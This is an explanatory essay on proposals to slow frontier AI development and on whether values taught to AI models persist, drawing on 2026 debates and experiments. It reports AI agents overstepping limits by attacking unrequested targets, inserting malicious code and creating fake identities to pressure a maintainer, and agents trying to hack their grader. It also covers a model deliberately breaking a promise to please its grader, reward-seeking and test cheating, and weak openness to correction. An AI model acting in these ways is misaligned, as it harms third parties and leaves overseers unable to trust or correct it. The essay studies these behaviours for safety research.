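Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had signed the employees' statement, and in September he called for a slowdown. But he agrees with Rosa about 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause "made little sense back then", because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models could not yet deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so studying their risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

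Amodei gives two reasons for changing course. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets they hadn't been asked to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

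This undercuts much of what Rosa told Forbes, because he had relied on agents being slow, easy to watch and confined to a game. But he was right to warn about large numbers of agents.

Amodei does not want to halt training. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic has committed to this by itself.
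2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that people can build it safely. His concern about authoritarian states is close to Rosa's worry about villains, but he explicitly rejects "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wants careful companies to set an example that puts pressure on the rest.

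He also suggests that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14 days by about two weeks. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These figures come from a highly uncertain model, but they suggest that a pause in training alone, like the one in the 2023 letter, would now delay dangerous capabilities very little.

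Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, therefore wants to pause AI research itself as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and merely slowing down, when he thinks the driver should stop the car.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects for a different reason. Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The same question applies to Rosa's "good guys". Even if their intentions are as good as Rosa thinks, they have a large financial interest in deciding to carry on.

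### Facts that would favour each side

The value of a pause depends largely on whether researchers could use the extra time. A slowdown is worth a lot if work on today's models produces safety methods that still work on the next generation. But if the serious problems show up only in more capable systems, Rosa is right that developers have to keep training and testing, and a pause mostly postpones the difficulty. Amodei thinks current models are already an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, which is a reason for slowing down that did not apply in 2023.

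Verification matters just as much. A pause is more practical if inspectors can find large training runs and check how companies use their chips, and much less practical if a lab can make dangerous progress with little equipment or hide its work. The think tank IFP has recommended that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, so governments still have much of this work to do.

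Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a pause would need China's agreement. If China's government were determined to race whatever anyone offered, even Lifland would resume development, though as slowly as possible without losing. Evidence of such determination would help Rosa's case a good deal, while a working agreement with China would remove much of the reason for hurrying.

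Rosa's argument that well-meaning developers should hurry depends on their being able to reliably give an AI good values, so evidence that they can would also support his case.

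## Whether taught values last and people stay in control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that nobody can give a very powerful AI good values with today's methods. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they start with training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the AI's outputs score well. Engineers don't write the AI's goals themselves, and they can't tell from the numbers what drives the finished system has. Many different sets of drives could have produced the same good scores, and nobody chose which set the system ended up with.

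Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the human taste for sweet things. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left people liking sweetness. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Someone watching early humans eat fruit could not have told a drive for sweetness from a drive for energy, because both led to the same behaviour until people were clever enough to make a sweetener. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to do something similar with whatever drives its training leaves in it, and do not expect humanity to survive that.

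For Rosa's School, this means that an AI could pass every lesson in honesty because of a drive that produces honest behavior only during lessons. The argument explains well why good marks prove little, but it is less convincing about how far an AI's drives will stray from what it was taught. Developers can test and retrain a model many times, whereas nothing inspected and corrected humans as they evolved.

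### What children bring to their lessons

Rosa's comparison with children is open to a basic objection from Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does. Byrnes argues that children are born with social drives, such as wanting the approval of people they admire, and that an AI has none unless somebody builds them in. A parent who tells a child off for grabbing a toy relies on the child caring what the parent thinks. Without that, the child may just learn to grab toys when nobody is looking. Some people grow up in kind homes and still become callous adults, which is some evidence that upbringing isn't enough.

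Rosa and Feyereisl allowed for inborn predispositions, so they could in principle have added social drives to the skills they planned to hard-code. Byrnes takes that approach seriously, but he knows of no good plan for reliably giving a brain-like AI a motivation that people have chosen, and he doesn't think anyone else has one.

Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with labelled videos. Suppose an AI watches Alice deceive Bob, with a label marking this as bad. Its teachers only want it to avoid deceiving others, but it might learn to dislike deception by anyone, which could give it a reason to control people. The teachers could label the AI's own actions instead, but then they would have trouble separating "it said something dishonest" from "it got caught saying something dishonest". Byrnes holds these views loosely and thinks that even a mediocre plan might turn out all right.

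His argument applies best to the School as GoodAI first planned it, with a pupil that starts from almost nothing. A language model learns from the writing of people who have social drives, and it can copy much of the behaviour those drives produce. It is harder to tell whether it also copies the drives.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are much more optimistic. Their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control* argues that developers have far more influence over an AI than parents have over a child, because developers can change its internal connections directly and run many controlled experiments on it. They put the chance of catastrophe at about 1%, excluding deliberate misuse. Neither they nor the pessimists appear to have argued with Rosa by name. The two sides disagree about the general idea that people can teach an AI values, and experiments from 2026 bear on several parts of it.

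### Whether an AI acts on what it knows

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could hack. It had switched off their safety filters, and they had access to the live internet. Agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took actions nobody had approved. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, with no known harm.

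An agent in a hacking test might reasonably assume that its targets are fake. Anthropic has described four other incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. An attack under those conditions is dangerous, but it isn't good evidence that the AI is indifferent to harm.

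If the AISI agents also believed their targets were fake, the incident is weak evidence about their values. But if they understood that the maintainer was a real person, it is evidence against the view that understanding is enough. An AI could then apply the concept of harm correctly and still attack, much as a person can explain why speeding is dangerous and still speed.

The setting was also unusual because the task was hacking. AISI said the test conditions do not reflect commercial use of Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

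*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, offers more encouraging evidence. The researchers listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They had a language model write realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as medicine and law, that tested these traits under pressure, along with criteria for a good answer to each. Then they trained two models with equal amounts of computing power. For one model, 5% of the training used the new conversations and rewarded it for showing the traits. The other had only standard training.

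The two models replied differently to a student who had lost the data from an enzyme experiment 45 minutes before the report was due and asked for something honest that would not ruin the grade. The standard model offered typical figures labelled as illustrative. The other model advised against inventing any numbers and suggested handing in an incomplete report with a note about the lost file.

The model with the extra lessons did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently by other researchers or teams, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and the model got significantly worse on three. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model whose extra lessons were only about health, and it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test that tempts a model to cheat at impossible coding tasks,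 for example, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where a higher score means less cheating.

As a control, they gave a model the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. It did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations, whereas the original lessons had produced significant gains on seven. The gains therefore depended on rewarding the model for handling moral problems well, not just on having it discuss them.

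Samyani and Jozdien (2026) independently replicated the main results in *Beneficial Trait RL* using GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The effects were much weaker on the other open models they tried. They suspect that the lessons they made themselves were not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

This is close to what Rosa hoped for, because lessons in one subject changed behaviour in others. It counts against the view that a model only learns narrow tricks. But a score of 0.400 still leaves plenty of cheating, and all these scores come from tests.

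A better experiment would give a model incentives to behave harmfully in situations it cannot tell from real use, and compare its behaviour with its answers about what is harmful. Researchers would also need to look inside the model for signs that it had detected a test. Rosa's side would have a very good case if the harmful behaviour became rare even without such signs, while the pessimists would have one if it became rare only when the model detected a test.

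### Learning the lesson or pleasing the teacher

A pupil who wants to be honest and a pupil who wants good marks will write the same essay on honesty if the teacher rewards honesty. Researchers call an AI a reward-seeker to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it expects to be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Ordinary tests can't identify a reward-seeker, because it does well on them.

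Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way around this. They worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and at OpenAI. Their method changes what a model believes about its grader and then measures how its behaviour changes:

1. The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos.
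2. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two.
3. Both copies get the same job. They have to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then complete a coding task that is hard to finish without it.
4. The researchers compare how often each copy breaks its promise.

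The documents describe what the grader and the leaders want but not how an AI behaves, so the model has no example to imitate. The grader and the leaders always want opposite things, so a model that follows the grader cannot be doing so to please the leaders.

The researchers applied this to early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The model broke its promise at these rates:

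| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be very honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. In one transcript, hand-picked by the researchers, it recalled that the leaders treat any broken commitment as a failure and reasoned about how graders usually score such tasks. It called its own plan "explicit deception", then made the promise and broke it anyway.

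The pattern also appeared in a task about falsifying reports and, less consistently, in trivial coding style choices such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leaders, and it mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please. It also gave a much higher reading for a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to cheat on coding tests than for the original. On one style choice, the cheating version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

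The o3 result is the most direct evidence that a model can learn to please its teacher, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on an open model, Olmo 3, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was too light or too different to produce it. The invented documents may also have worked poorly, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust theirs many times. They warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

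### Why a broad curriculum could make this worse

Training can strengthen a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. In a simplified form:

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. Flattering answers score 0.7 on average and the others 0.5, perhaps because confident answers tend to be both better and more flattering. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their scores, the share of flattering ones rises from 50% to about 58% after one round, even though nobody set out to reward flattery. The paper's toy experiment followed the same pattern, with a trait becoming more common if it went along with good answers and rarer if it went along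 with bad ones. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Working out what is being rewarded helps in every environment, unlike a trick for solving mazes. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training likewise lets reward-seeking dominate by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

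This is awkward for Rosa, whose School was supposed to cover as many skills as possible. A wide range of lessons should give an AI general abilities, but it may also make the AI good at passing tests in general.

The prediction doesn't imply that training must produce reward-seeking, because a model that sincerely tries to do what its developers intend also scores well on every task if the grading is good. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that training could favour, and calls it "far from certain" that they will arise. It mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a certain shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to disobey.

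The order of lessons may matter as well. Geodesic, a research group, studies what a model is like before heavy reward-based training begins. It uses a toy model to illustrate a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which tendencies that start out stronger increase their lead over the others. If real training works this way, developers should teach good values before most of the reward-based training. GoodAI left values for later, but developers who start from a language model can teach them first.

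The obvious next experiment is to give a model the lessons that Jagadeesh and colleagues designed, then change its beliefs about the grader as Højmark and colleagues did. If the model kept its promises whatever it believed the grader would reward, over several training runs and on long tasks, it would have learned something much closer to honesty. If its honesty changed with those beliefs, the lessons would mainly have taught it to behave in ways it expected the grader to reward.

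### After the lessons stop

Rosa wants AI to remain a tool, but the School was supposed to lead to an AI that keeps learning when nobody needs its help and improves itself beyond human abilities. He also wants AI to design other AIs. People can test a tool today and expect it to work the same way next month, but an AI that learns by itself may have changed by then. An AI that it designed may never have had the School's lessons.

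Byrnes argued in reply to Belrose and Pope that if an AI learns from everything it does, even reading the morning newspaper, the results of experiments on yesterday's version may not hold for today's. Belrose answered that researchers can test for this by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and seeing what happens. This should work for modest amounts of learning. It is much harder for an AI that will keep learning for years, including things its teachers cannot follow, because researchers would have to see the results of those years before releasing it.

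Freezing an AI's network would not guarantee that its taught values last, since a Badger agent's behaviour could still change through its memories. Unlike parents with a child, developers could at least erase those memories.

So far, researchers have mostly tested whether good behaviour survives deliberate attempts to undermine it. Jagadeesh and colleagues gave their models a prompt that steered them towards bad medical advice. Across five health evaluations, the standard model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the average for the model with the extra lessons fell from 0.455 to about 0.336.

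They also retrained models to give bad medical advice. On one of the two health tests, the model with the extra lessons got almost as bad as the comparison model. But the damage spread much less to other subjects, with its score on a set of general alignment questions falling by 0.07, compared with 0.46. The comparison model had not been through any reward-based training, so the protection may come from that kind of training in general and not from the lessons in good traits. Neither experiment involves an AI that drifts through its own learning over a long period.

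Lasting values can also make control harder. Resistance to retraining helps when a criminal is doing the retraining, but it also gets in the way when developers are trying to fix a mistake. The model with the extra lessons responded to a helpful prompt about as much as the standard one, so the lessons had not simply made it less responsive to prompts. But that prompt reinforced what the lessons had already taught. A correction that goes against something the AI has learned is a harder case, and Jagadeesh and colleagues found that openness to correction remains a relative weakness of recent models.

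Belrose and Pope expect that when AIs design other AIs, each controllable generation will help people control the next. This could work if each generation really shares its developers' aims. But a generation that behaves well only because people are watching is a poor choice to train a successor that people will find even harder to watch.

The incidents of July 2026 also show how much human control depends on noticing problems in time. AISI's agents were active over four days, and it was the project's maintainer who rejected the malicious code. iTnews also reported that AISI was adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and had searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic had so many transcripts to check that it used Claude to review 9.2 million of them. People were still in charge of that search, but relied on Claude to identify what other copies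 of it had done.

Rosa's two aims would look compatible if an AI still acted on its original values and accepted correction, including an order to stop, after months of learning without a teacher in a closed environment. Researchers would have to repeat this test on any AI it helped design. If the values faded, developers could still build useful AI that learns in short stretches and is tested after each one, but they would have to keep teaching it and could not let it graduate.
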